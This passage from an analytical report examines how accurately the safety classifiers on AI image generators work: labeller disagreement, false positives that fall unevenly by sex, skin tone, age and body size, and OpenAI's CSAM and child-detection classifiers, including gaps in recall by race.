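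Song and colleagues chose images near the boundaries of the policies, so all three models would probably do better on ordinary pictures. The scores also don't separate AI-generated images from other images. Still, they suggest that providers can't assume a capable general-purpose model will follow their written policies.

### Disagreement among the people who label images

A classifier can only be as accurate as the labels allow. Researchers often report agreement among labellers as Fleiss' kappa:

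κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of labellers, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For UnsafeBench, kappa was 0.47, which is usually considered moderate agreement. Judging by how common the three labels were, two labellers would agree on about 37% of images by chance, so this kappa means they chose the same label for roughly two images in three. Some of their disagreements were only about whether an image was usable, and a third person helped settle disputes, so the final labels are probably more reliable than this suggests.

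Mistakes in the labels can make even a perfect classifier look bad. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 test images are unsafe, and that people mislabel 10% of the unsafe images and 10% of the harmless ones. They would label 4,200 images as unsafe, of which 600 are actually harmless. A perfect classifier would flag only 3,600 of those 4,200 images, so its measured recall would be 86%.

The effect is far worse if unsafe images are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 images are unsafe, the same labellers would mark 1,080 as unsafe, 990 of them wrongly. The perfect classifier's measured recall would be about 8%. Testing on a realistic mix of images therefore requires extremely accurate labels.

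Some disagreements aren't mistakes. In Adversarial Nibbler, participants marked 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the professional raters confirmed only 3. Participants marked 821 images as sexual, and a majority of the raters confirmed 769. Quaye and colleagues think that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly affect what they see as a stereotype.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied this with 1,000 prompt-image pairs from a larger version of the same collection. They favoured pairs that had divided the original raters, and recruited 637 people of varying age, sex and ethnicity to judge them. Agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa. Women tended to give higher harm ratings than men, and Black raters higher ones than white raters, but both differences were small. About 55% of the time, a randomly chosen woman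 would rate an image as more harmful than a randomly chosen man would.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared these ratings with those of the original policy-trained raters, who had called 24% of the images unsafe, and two moderation models, ShieldGemma (25%) and LlavaGuard (34%). These totals are fairly close, but all three agreed that an image was unsafe in only 9% of cases. All three also missed many images involving bias that the more varied group had rated unsafe. A classifier can therefore match a company's trained raters quite well and still let through images that many users consider harmful.

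The raters in both projects saw the prompt as well as the image. One of the prompts was "muslim drinking", and a picture of a man with a glass might seem harmless to someone who hadn't read the prompt. A classifier that sees only the image has less information than the raters, so some of its apparent misses may be unavoidable.

### Disputed policies and unusual test sets

People who agree about what an image shows can still disagree about whether to allow it. For a provider that allows painted nudes, some of the misses in UnsafeBench count as correct decisions, and some of the correct detections count as false positives. MultiHeaded did better than LAION's classifier on AI-generated sexual images, but LAION's might do better under this looser policy.

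Piao and colleagues show how much the policy can affect the number of images judged unsafe. They collected unsafe images and used an AI image editor to make a harmless version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the same images under five policies, from one that permits almost all expression to one that forbids even a kiss. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the loosest policy to 59% under the strictest. Recall is undefined under the loosest policy because no images were labelled unsafe.

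Benchmarks also differ in what they include. *SafeVision* (2025) introduced a set of 2,863 hand-labelled images, 77% of them AI-generated, with separate categories for alcohol and identity cards, two categories that UnsafeBench lacks. A classifier's scores on the two sets could therefore differ a lot, even if it recognised the contents of both equally well.

Precision also depends on the share of images that are unsafe. The safety checker's precision in Adversarial Nibbler was 96%, but about 70% of those images were unsafe. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be only about 4% in a service where 0.5% of images are unsafe. Its actual precision might be higher, because a participant had considered even the harmless images in Adversarial Nibbler unsafe, and the checker may rarely flag ordinary pictures. To find out, a provider would have to measure the false positive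 rate on its own traffic.

### Automated graders

Labelling images by hand is slow and unpleasant, so researchers increasingly use models to do it. After the test on 400 images, Leng and colleagues used the Moderation API to label 82,880 generated images. If it disagreed with people as often as in that test, about 9,000 of those labels would be wrong.

Errors of this size can change a study's conclusions. Leng and colleagues used the Moderation API to test whether Stable Diffusion and similar generators produce fewer unsafe images than newer generators built on language models. Based on its labels, they do. The researchers repeated the analysis with MultiHeaded and got broadly the same result, but not for every model. On one set of detailed prompts, the Moderation API labelled a smaller share of images unsafe for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large than for Janus, one of the newer generators. MultiHeaded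 labelled 38% unsafe for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 31% for Janus.

Automated labels are a particular problem when they are used to test another classifier, because the labeling model and the classifier may make the same mistakes. If Qu and colleagues had used GPT-4V to label UnsafeBench, Q16 would have seemed correct on all 58 hateful images that both models missed. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 may have this weakness too, since they come from an automated grader.

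Using several graders can make labels more reliable, but discarding the images they disagree on can make a test too easy. For *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o label each image separately and kept only the images on which the two models agreed. People checked a sample of 4,500 items from the wider dataset, which also includes requests and responses, and found 94.3% correct. But the discarded images probably include many of the hardest cases, so a classifier could do well on the rest and still struggle with borderline images.

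Song and colleagues had three models answer factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and took the majority answer to each question. Fixed rules then used these answers to determine whether the image violated a given policy. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers. Separating the questions from the rules makes it easier to trace a wrong label to its cause, but all three models could still overlook the same detail.

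### Errors that providers don't see

A provider could avoid many of these problems by checking how its classifier performs on real users' images. But if its staff review only the images that the classifier flags, they can measure precision but not recall, because they never see the unsafe images it missed. User reports would reveal some of these misses, but someone who wanted an unsafe image has little reason to report it.

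The solution is to review a random sample of the images that passed, which takes a lot of work when misses are rare. In the earlier example of a service checking a million images, the classifier catches 4,500 unsafe images and misses 500. Those 500 are among 975,600 images that passed, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about five. Finding five would be consistent with a recall from about 80% to 97%.

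Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on images that scored just below the threshold. They can then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They would still need to check some images with very low scores, because reviewing only images near the threshold would never find a violent image that a nudity detector scored close to zero.

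## Whose harmless images are wrongly blocked?

In tests on ordinary photographs, classifiers for sexual content usually flag harmless images of women more often than harmless images of men. The gap ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 28, depending on the classifier and the photographs. There is less evidence on skin tone, age, body size and gender identity. Very little of it comes from AI-generated images, partly because an output classifier hides the pictures it blocks, so researchers often can't tell whether those pictures were harmless.

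### The 2024 audit

Leu and colleagues took the most detailed measurements, using only photographs. They tested three free classifiers: NSFW-CNN, LAION's CLIP-based classifier and Stable Diffusion's safety checker. NSFW-CNN scores each image in five categories, and the researchers counted an image as flagged only if its "porn" score was above 0.7, however high it scored in the milder "sexy" category.

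The photographs came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a set of captioned pictures that Google gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, a research collection with stricter selection. Crowd workers had already labelled the people in both by perceived sex and skin tone, and those in GCC also by perceived age. Leu and colleagues kept only photographs in which everyone had the same label, so the comparison by sex excluded pictures of a man and a woman together. As a control, they ran the classifiers on 11,685 photographs without people.

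The table shows the false positive rates by perceived sex.

| | No people | GCC: women | GCC: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11,685 | 4,037 | 7,069 | 3,611 | 8,017 |
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's classifier | 0.01% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Safety checker | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

(The paper gives 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on photographs without people, but the 10 flags it reports are 0.09% of 11,685.)

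LAION's classifier wrongly flagged nearly one in five GCC photographs of women, 28 times its rate for men. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because the rates by sex imply about 795 flagged photographs but the paper reports 834. Even if the roughly 39 unaccounted for all showed men, the rate for women would be about 15 times the rate for men.

The gap was much smaller for the safety checker. In MSCOCO, it flagged 45 photographs of women and 99 of men, or 1.2% of each group. Its rate for photographs without people was similar, so there is little sign that the presence of a person made a difference in this collection. In GCC, its rate was 1.4 percentage points higher for women, a difference unlikely to be due to chance given the number of photographs.

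The safety checker's results matter most for image generators because it is the only one of the three classifiers that Leu and colleagues list as a filter on generated images. LAION supplied its classifier to help people filter a collection of web images, so 18.5% is not the error rate of Stable Diffusion's filter.

### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers flagged harmless photographs of people with lighter skin more often than those of people with darker skin.

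| | GCC: lighter | GCC: darker | MSCOCO: lighter | MSCOCO: darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8,607 | 1,048 | 10,635 | 1,358 |
| NSFW-CNN | 0.73% | 0.10% | 0.49% | 0.22% |
| LAION's classifier | 8.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Safety checker | 5.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Some of these rates are based on very few flagged images. NSFW-CNN's 0.10% for darker skin in GCC comes from a single photograph. The other two classifiers each flagged between 10 and 20 photographs of darker-skinned people in each collection. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the counts are too small to measure it precisely.

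Part of the gap by skin tone may really be a gap by sex. In the GCC labels collected for *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), 13,651 of the 22,098 people perceived as White were perceived as men. Women therefore made up at most 38% of this group, compared with 22% of the 3,664 people perceived as Black. If LAION's classifier had flagged 18.5% of women and 0.7% of men regardless of skin tone, it would have flagged about 7.5% of the White group and 4.7% of the Black group. The actual rates were 8.4% for lighter skin and 1.9% for darker skin, so the mix of sexes could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. This estimate is rough because perceived race isn't the same as skin tone and the counts are of people rather than photographs.

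The results by age come from GCC only.

| | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 745 | 2,535 | 2,980 | 223 |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LAION's classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Safety checker | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The paper's text and table give conflicting results for children. According to the text, LAION's classifier flagged children most often and the safety checker flagged young adults most often. The table, which the figures above follow, shows the reverse. LAION's classifier flagged young adults about ten times as often as children, while the safety checker flagged children most often, at 68 of 745 photographs. NSFW-CNN also flagged children most often, but it flagged only 8 photographs of them, and its rate for young adults was nearly the same.

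Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. Leu and colleagues counted these as errors because the photographs were innocent, but a company that runs an image generator might well want to block a generated picture of an unclothed baby.

### What seems to trigger a false alarm

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of a photograph caused the wrong flags. For the two CLIP-based classifiers, they covered random parts of an image and recorded how the result changed. For NSFW-CNN, they used Grad-CAM, which estimates each region's influence from the network's internal calculations.

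With LAION's classifier, almost every map centred on a face, even when the picture had a more sexual tone. In one photograph, the map highlighted a woman's face although the man beside her was showing much more skin. The few men whose photographs the classifiers flagged often had features that the researchers associated with femininity or gender nonconformity.

NSFW-CNN's maps highlighted hands, women's faces and people eating. The safety checker also flagged people eating, but its maps centred on the food rather than the mouth. It reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, and was the only one of the three to flag pictures of food alone. This fits its design, since a picture of a sausage may be close enough to a stored concept such as "sex" to be flagged even with no person in it.

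A heat map shows which part of an image affected the classifier's decision but not why, so the researchers couldn't tell whether NSFW-CNN had linked open mouths with sex or was reacting to the amount of skin in a close-up. They also identified the themes by looking at examples and didn't report how often each one occurred.

The safety checker seems to make odd mistakes on generated images too. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the checker blacked out 1.76% of about 262,000 images generated from a long list of terms. Some of the terms were sexual, so many of these blocks were probably correct, but the checker also blacked out images for "System Clock".

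### Could the photographs explain the gaps?

Leu and colleagues didn't match the photographs for clothing or pose, and women and men do different things in them. According to Garcia and colleagues, 42.8% of the women in the labelled GCC photographs were posing and 5.1% were doing sports, compared with 21.0% and 26.9% of the men.

Suppose a classifier flagged only people who were posing, and flagged posing women and posing men at the same rate. Because posing is about twice as common among the women, their false positive rate would be about twice as high. The difference in posing could therefore account for the whole GCC gap in the safety checker, whose rate for women was only 1.35 times its rate for men, but not for a factor of 6, as with NSFW-CNN, or 28, as with LAION's classifier.

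Clothing might explain more. If the posing women were often in swimwear and the posing men in suits, a classifier that reacted only to bare skin would still flag far more women. Nobody labelled the clothing, so the audit can't rule this out. The photograph of the woman beside the more exposed man is only weak evidence against this explanation, because it is a single picture.

Measuring bare skin directly is one way to separate the two explanations. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of the models that developers use to score and improve generated images, used both an NSFW classifier and a measure of the share of skin visible in each picture. The study warns that NSFW classifiers may flag some identities or bodies more than others. An audit could use the same skin measure to compare how often classifiers flag women and men who show similar amounts of skin.

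The audit also assumed that every photograph was harmless. Google had removed pornography when it built GCC, but Leu and colleagues didn't have people check each remaining picture against a policy. They mention some of the flagged pictures had a more sexual tone. If suggestive photographs of women are more common on the web than suggestive photographs of men, a strict provider would consider some of the 18.5% correctly flagged. MSCOCO probably contains less of this material, but LAION's classifier still flagged women in it more than six times as often as men.

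The labels are more reliable for sex than for skin tone or age. In part of GCC, Garcia and colleagues measured agreement between annotators and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for sex, 0.59 for lighter or darker skin and 0.44 for age. Random labelling mistakes usually make groups look more alike than they are, so the true gaps by skin tone and age could be larger than measured.

The audit didn't measure misses, so it can't show whether the extra false alarms for women came with fewer missed sexual images of women. It also doesn't show that classifiers work better for people with darker skin. A classifier that reacts less to darker skin would raise fewer false alarms for these people but might also miss more sexual images of them.

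### Nude art

Nude art allows a different comparison between the sexes because both the women and the men in it are undressed. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three classifiers on 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt, 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed, and about 3,000 pornographic images from Reddit. None of the art was AI-generated. The researchers counted every artwork as safe, so each flag on one was a false positive.

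| | WikiArt: women | WikiArt: men | Art that platforms had removed | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 34.7% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 47.9% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 21.5% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Private Detector, a classifier from the dating app Bumble, flagged nudes of women about one and a half times as often as nudes of men, and both differences were statistically significant. OpenNSFW2, based on a Yahoo classifier, flagged both sexes at almost the same rate. These gaps are far smaller than the one Leu and colleagues found with LAION's classifier. Clothing may explain part of that larger gap, but the comparison is only weak evidence for this because the classifiers are different.

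Riccio and colleagues point out that Private Detector is simply more permissive about nudity. This makes it look like the best choice for artists, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography.

Errors also varied by period. OpenNSFW2 flagged about half of the nudes of women from before 1800, but only a fifth of those from 2000 onwards. Older paintings may look more like photographs to a classifier, though the researchers didn't test this.

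False positive rates varied widely between artists. All three classifiers flagged the same 81 of the 3,173 WikiArt images, and 11 of those were by the Russian painter Zinaida Serebriakova, who had only 53 works in the collection. All three flagged only 3 of Amedeo Modigliani's 54 works. An average false positive rate for "art" is therefore a poor guide to how often a filter would wrongly block a particular artist's work.

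These results matter only to providers that allow artistic nudity.

### "Raciness" scores and medical images

Large technology companies sell classifiers that rate how sexually suggestive an image is, a quality some of them call "raciness". For The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The photographs showed women and men in underwear, exercising or having medical examinations with partial nudity.

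In one comparison, Microsoft's tool scored a photograph of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and one of two men in underwear 14%. Microsoft's tool also classified a photograph of a pregnant woman's belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence, and Google's rated it "very likely" to be racy.

In the most informative test, Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, photographed himself in long trousers with a bare chest, and Microsoft's tool gave the picture a raciness score below 22%. When he put on a bra, which covered more of his skin, the score rose to 97%. When he held the bra beside him instead, it was 99%. Because the same man appeared in every photo, a woman's face or body can't explain the jump. The tool had apparently learned to treat the bra itself as a sign of sexual content, which would mostly affect pictures of women.

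The Guardian chose its examples by hand and didn't calculate false positive rates, so the investigation shows that large gaps occur but not how common they are. Microsoft disputed the broader conclusion. Its chief responsible AI officer said the company's initial results didn't suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women. Amazon replied that its tool only labels images and that human moderators make the decision.

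A provider also doesn't have to block an image because of its raciness score, and one that allows underwear might ignore the score altogether. The medical pictures are harder to dismiss, because the tools classified them as explicit rather than merely suggestive. The journalists tested the tools on a photograph from the US National Cancer Institute that demonstrates a breast examination. Microsoft's tool classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classified it as "explicit nudity". Google's gave it the highest raciness score.

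The same problem affects images that people upload. In October 2020, an Instagram user inspired by a women's health campaign in Brazil posted a pink picture about the signs of breast cancer, and Facebook's automated systems removed it for nudity. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal because the policy allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness.

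The company, now called Meta, later improved its software's ability to recognise text about breast cancer in an image. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, this sent human reviewers 2,500 posts in one 30-day period in 2023 that the system would previously have removed. Meta doesn't say how many of these the reviewers allowed, or how many breast cancer posts there were in total, so an error rate can't be calculated.

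### Body size, breastfeeding and childbirth in generated images

The concern that filters wrongly block images of larger people is older than image generators. Early nudity detectors counted the pixels that looked like skin and flagged an image if their share was too high. A photo of a larger person in a bikini was more likely to be flagged than one of a smaller person in the same pose, because skin filled more of the picture. Riccio and colleagues mention this weakness in their study of art but didn't measure it. Modern classifiers don't use a fixed limit on skin.

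A little evidence comes from generated images. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) tested 161 prompts on five image generators. Most of the prompts asked for a realistic portrait of someone who might face social stigma. The generators blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts, most often by rejecting the prompt before making an image.

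Two generators from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, accepted a request for a portrait of "an obese person" but then classified the result as NSFW. Two systems did the same with "a person with severe acne". The prompts didn't include matching portraits of a slimmer person or someone with clear skin, so it isn't certain that weight or acne caused the blocks.

Four of the five systems rejected the prompt for a breastfeeding baby before generating an image, so their output classifiers played no part in that refusal. For menstruation and childbirth, most systems generated images and then withheld them. Improving the output classifiers would therefore not be enough to unblock the breastfeeding prompt. Relaxing the prompt filters might not be enough either, because the output classifiers might then block the images.

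In some systems, the prompt filters also appeared to be stricter about artistic nudity than the output classifiers. Every system rejected any prompt that contained the word "nude", including one for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. But when the researchers asked for a new version of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* without using the word, some systems produced and displayed nude figures.

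Riccio and colleagues didn't repeat their prompts with different random seeds, the starting numbers that make each generated image different. A second attempt at any of these portraits might have passed. They also couldn't see the withheld images, and a request for an ordinary portrait can produce an unexpectedly sexual one.

### Transgender people in generated images

This uncertainty matters even more for the main evidence on gender identity, which comes from *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023). The researchers gave Stable Diffusion and two other generators prompts that combined neutral scenes with terms for different gender identities. Stable Diffusion's filter blacked out some of the results, most often for the identity "transgender". The blacked-out images included results for "Transgender man at a corporate event" and "A woman".

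The same prompt could produce three visible images and one black square, so the filter was reacting to the pictures rather than the wording. But Ungless and colleagues don't give a blocking rate for each group, and no one saw the blocked images.

Some of the blocked images may really have been sexual. Six people labelled 984 of the images from the three generators and marked 12% of the images for trans terms as containing nudity or implied nudity, significantly more than for terms such as "woman" or "man" alone. The filter also let through pornographic images, some with graphic detail. A transgender user could therefore be harmed twice, first when the generator sexualises an innocent request and again when the filter withholds the result. Or the filter could be blocking harmless pictures of transgender people. Only this second case is a false positive, but the black squares look the same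 in both.

Riccio and colleagues found no blocks when they asked the five generators for portraits of "a person with gender non-conforming appearance" and "a person undergoing gender transition". This is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because they tried each prompt only once on each system and didn't use the word "transgender".

### Women and men in generated images

The evidence on sex is also inconclusive. Garcia and colleagues used the captions of 4,614 GCC photographs as prompts for Stable Diffusion, and the safety checker flagged 36 of the images. Captions of photographs of women made up 35% of the prompts but produced 52% of the flagged images. The published percentages fit a total of 31 flagged images rather than 36, which would mean 16 from captions of women and 11 from captions of men. These numbers are so small that chance could explain the difference. Garcia and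 colleagues also note that they can't tell whether the generator made more sexual images from the women's captions or the safety checker was more likely to flag images of women.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined a large sample of images from CivitAI, a site where people share image generators and the images they make. The site had rated 85.4% of the images of women above its safest level, compared with 73.7% of the images of men. These ratings come from Amazon's classifier, other automated tools and human reviewers. CivitAI's users may make more sexual images of women, so the difference alone isn't evidence of false positives, however large the sample.

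*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled study with the same difficulty. The researchers generated 26,400 images with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that differed only in sex, race and an attribute such as "happy" or "trustworthy". They noticed that the women more often had bare shoulders or visible cleavage, and ran an NSFW detector to check this impression, though they acknowledge that such detectors may be biased towards flagging women. Even otherwise identical prompts don't guarantee a fair comparison, because the generator may dress women and men differently.

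Filters can also wrongly block images of men. *Selective Amnesia* (2023), a study of how to make generators forget unwanted concepts, inspected generated images and found that NudeNet often labelled men's bare chests as women's breasts. A provider that allows bare-chested men but not bare-breasted women, and enforces this rule with NudeNet's labels, would wrongly block some pictures of men at the beach. The study didn't report a rate for this labelling error.

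To measure false positives properly, researchers would need to generate images with the filter switched off, ask people which ones are harmless, and then count how many of those the filter flags in each perceived group. They would also need to choose prompts carefully, because raters in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) gave images of both women and men higher NSFW ratings when the prompts used negative descriptions. The raters also judged that 86.5% of the images showed people with lighter skin. At that rate, researchers would need more than 7,000 images to get 1,000 of people with darker skin, and a classifier with a 2% false positive rate would wrongly flag only about 20 of those.

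## Whose abuse is missed, and how are children told from adults?

OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% of those tagged with other racial groups, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. They know of no other developer that publishes such figures, so it is unclear whether the gap is typical. A second OpenAI classifier, which detects whether an uploaded picture shows a child, misclassified about one in five adults as children in a 2025 test. OpenAI had tuned it to err in that direction.

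Neither result comes from a filter on a generator's finished pictures, so applying them to such a filter is an inference.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI released the CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026 with a model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how its developer built and tested it, and where it performs poorly (OpenAI, 2026). Model cards have become standard for AI models since researchers proposed them in 2019, but this was the first for a CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free software for safety teams and worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to one of its products, so it has an interest in the launch.

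Organisations use classifiers like this one to filter uploads, to decide which reports to investigate first and to help identify victims. The consequences of a miss depend on the use. Other people may see an image that a filter misses, whereas an investigator may still find the image later if the classifier only sorts a queue of reports.

The training and test images came from past cases through NCMEC, so their labels are probably more reliable than those in most image benchmarks. But outside researchers can't easily repeat the test, and it covers only abuse that somebody noticed and reported. ROOST warns that hotline figures reflect how much abuse is detected and reported rather than how much occurs. If existing tools and moderators overlooked some kinds of abuse, those kinds will also be rare in the test data, and the measured recall could be too high.

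OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on images set aside from training, and online, on real traffic. Only the offline test can measure recall directly.

### Misses by race and age

The figures by race that Rodriguez and colleagues take from the card are for the classifier's main detection signal. The second row of the table follows from the first.

| | Images tagged Black | Other racial groups |
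|---|---|---|
| Abuse images caught (recall) | 61.3% | 84.5–90.3% |
| Abuse images missed | 38.7% | 9.7–15.5% |

The classifier missed abuse images tagged Black between 2.5 and 4 times as often as those from the other groups. Given 1,000 abuse images from each group, it would miss 387 of those tagged Black and between 97 and 155 from each of the other groups.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between groups if the images are independent of one another. A rate of 61.3% requires a sample of at least 31 images, of which the classifier would have caught 19. Even with so few, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, and the smallest gap between groups is 23 points. But the images may not be independent, because one case can produce many similar pictures, and a few difficult cases could then lower the rate for a whole group.

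The labels are also crude. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is the only information an image classifier has. Two children with very different skin tones may both have the label "Black". The gap shows that something about these images makes them harder for the classifier, but we can't tell from the label alone whether the cause is skin tone, lighting, image quality or the kind of case.

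An overall recall figure would hide most of the gap. Suppose that 10% of abuse images have the tag "Black" and that recall is 87% for the rest. Overall recall would then be about 84%, only three points lower.

If classifiers react less to darker skin, that could explain both the result and the lower false positive rates for darker skin in the audit by Leu and colleagues. But the classifiers, images and labels differ, so this is only a hint. Checking it would require false positive and false negative rates for the same classifier, broken down by the same groups.

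OpenAI reported results by sex and estimated age. According to ROOST, the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children. These children can't report abuse themselves, so if the classifier misses an image, the abuse may never be discovered.

### What does "48% fewer flags" mean?

In the online test, which used images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, times as high.

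The number of false alarms must have fallen by more than 48%, because all of the images that dropped out of the queue were harmless ones, at least on balance. If p is the old tool's precision, then

reduction in false alarms = 0.48 / (1 − p)

Suppose the old tool flagged 10,000 images, of which 1,000 showed abuse. The new classifier would flag 5,200 images to find the same 1,000, and false alarms would fall 53%, from 9,000 to 4,200. If 4,000 of the original 10,000 had shown abuse, false alarms would fall 80%, from 6,000 to 1,200.

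With fewer false alarms, reviewers have fewer pictures to check, and strangers see fewer of users' innocent family photographs. This doesn't show that the new classifier protects more children. Even if it finds the same number of abusive images as the old one, it could find more abuse of one group and less of another.

The test also doesn't show how much abuse both tools missed. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company's experts review content only when a classifier flags it. If the online test used the same process, an image that neither tool flagged would have counted as harmless by default.

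Three companies that tried the classifier early also reported results, but each measured something different:

- fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, found that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. This is close to a precision figure, but only for the highest scores. The other 28% may include known CSAM as well as harmless images.
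- invideo AI, a video-making service, banned the user in one of every four flagged cases. A ban depends on the company's rules as well as on what the image shows, so the other three cases weren't necessarily mistakes.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a recall figure, and it covers only that kind of material.

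These results suggest that a flag is far from proof, though it would be a mistake to rank or average them. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that OpenAI says a score can't establish that an image shows abuse and that an expert has to look at the image. To get free access to the tool, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

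### From uploads to generated images

According to AiSeek, the images in the online test came from ChatGPT users, and the results may differ on other services. Switching from uploads to a generator's output is a bigger change than switching services. People upload holiday photographs, screenshots and scanned documents, almost none of which resemble CSAM. A generator's output contains a different mix, and much of the worst material never reaches the output filter because earlier safeguards refuse the request. The images that do reach it may be more ambiguous than abuse images from past cases.

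Images of abuse are likely to be very rare in either setting, so precision could be far lower than on a test set. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card warns about this difference. If one image in 10,000 showed abuse, and a classifier caught 84% of those images but wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000, about 12 of every 13 flags would be wrong.

The card reports some results on AI-generated CSAM as well as photographic material, but OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

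A provider can't test its CSAM filter by trying to make its own generator produce abuse images and counting how many the filter stops. OpenAI says US law prohibits this kind of testing with CSAM, even if the material is simulated. Companies can test most other filters this way, as OpenAI did with thousands of hostile prompts for ChatGPT Images 2.0. For CSAM, they have to rely on existing material and on whatever their filters catch after release.

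In March 2025, OpenAI used Thorn's classifier on both uploaded images and images that ChatGPT generated, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The addendum gives no error rates for the classifier on either type of image.

### How well can a classifier tell a child from an adult?

The same document also has figures for OpenAI's photorealistic-person classifier. When ChatGPT's new image generator launched, users could not edit uploaded pictures of realistic-looking children, and OpenAI built the classifier to enforce this rule. It gave each upload one of three labels: "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult" or "photorealistic child". If a picture showed both an adult and a child, the correct label was "photorealistic child".

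OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed a photorealistic person.

| | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113 children and misclassified 206 of the 919 adults. It overlooked only about 20 people in the whole test, so at most about 20 of those 206 adults can have been labelled "no photorealistic person". It must have labelled the rest, at least 180 or so, as children, which is about one in five of all the adults.

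The classifier also applied the label "child" to roughly 70 pictures that showed no photorealistic person, such as drawings. The published figures imply that it applied the label about 1,350 times in total and was wrong in about 270 cases, of which only about 200 were pictures of adults.

OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children, and acknowledges that it may wrongly flag younger-looking adults. This choice is easy to defend for this particular rule. If the classifier mistakes an adult for a child, that person can't edit a picture of themselves, which is annoying. The opposite error may let someone alter a real child's photograph, although the other safeguards still apply.

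However, the mistakes are probably spread very unevenly across ages, because the classifier is unlikely to mistake many 60-year-olds for children. If adults under 30 made up 40% of the adult pictures and accounted for all of the mistakes, the classifier would get about half of their pictures wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the ages of the adults in the test or explain how it chose the pictures. A set with many young-looking adults would make the classifier seem worse than it is on everyday uploads.

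Precision could also be much lower in everyday use, because the test contained more children than adults. If children appeared in one in ten uploaded pictures of people, and the classifier still mistook a fifth of adults for children, only about a third of the pictures it labelled "child" would show a child.

The same error rate would be more serious in a CSAM filter that combines a nudity detector with an age estimate. If a service allowed nude images of adults and its age estimator made the same mistakes as OpenAI's classifier, the filter would treat about 2,000 of every 10,000 such images as suspected CSAM. Many of the young-looking adults in them would have posted a legal picture of themselves, and a reviewer would then have to decide whether they were children. A service that bans all nudity would block these images anyway, but the age estimate might still determine whether the company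 reported the user.

### Age errors between groups

OpenAI doesn't break down its results for the photorealistic-person classifier by race or sex. According to François and colleagues, buyers of combined CSAM filters typically can't find out how the filters' age estimators perform across different groups.

A simple model shows why the answer matters. Suppose an age estimator makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3 years, and also guesses 2 years too high, on average, for people in one group. If a is a person's true age, b is the average error for that person's group and c is the age below which the filter treats someone as a child, then

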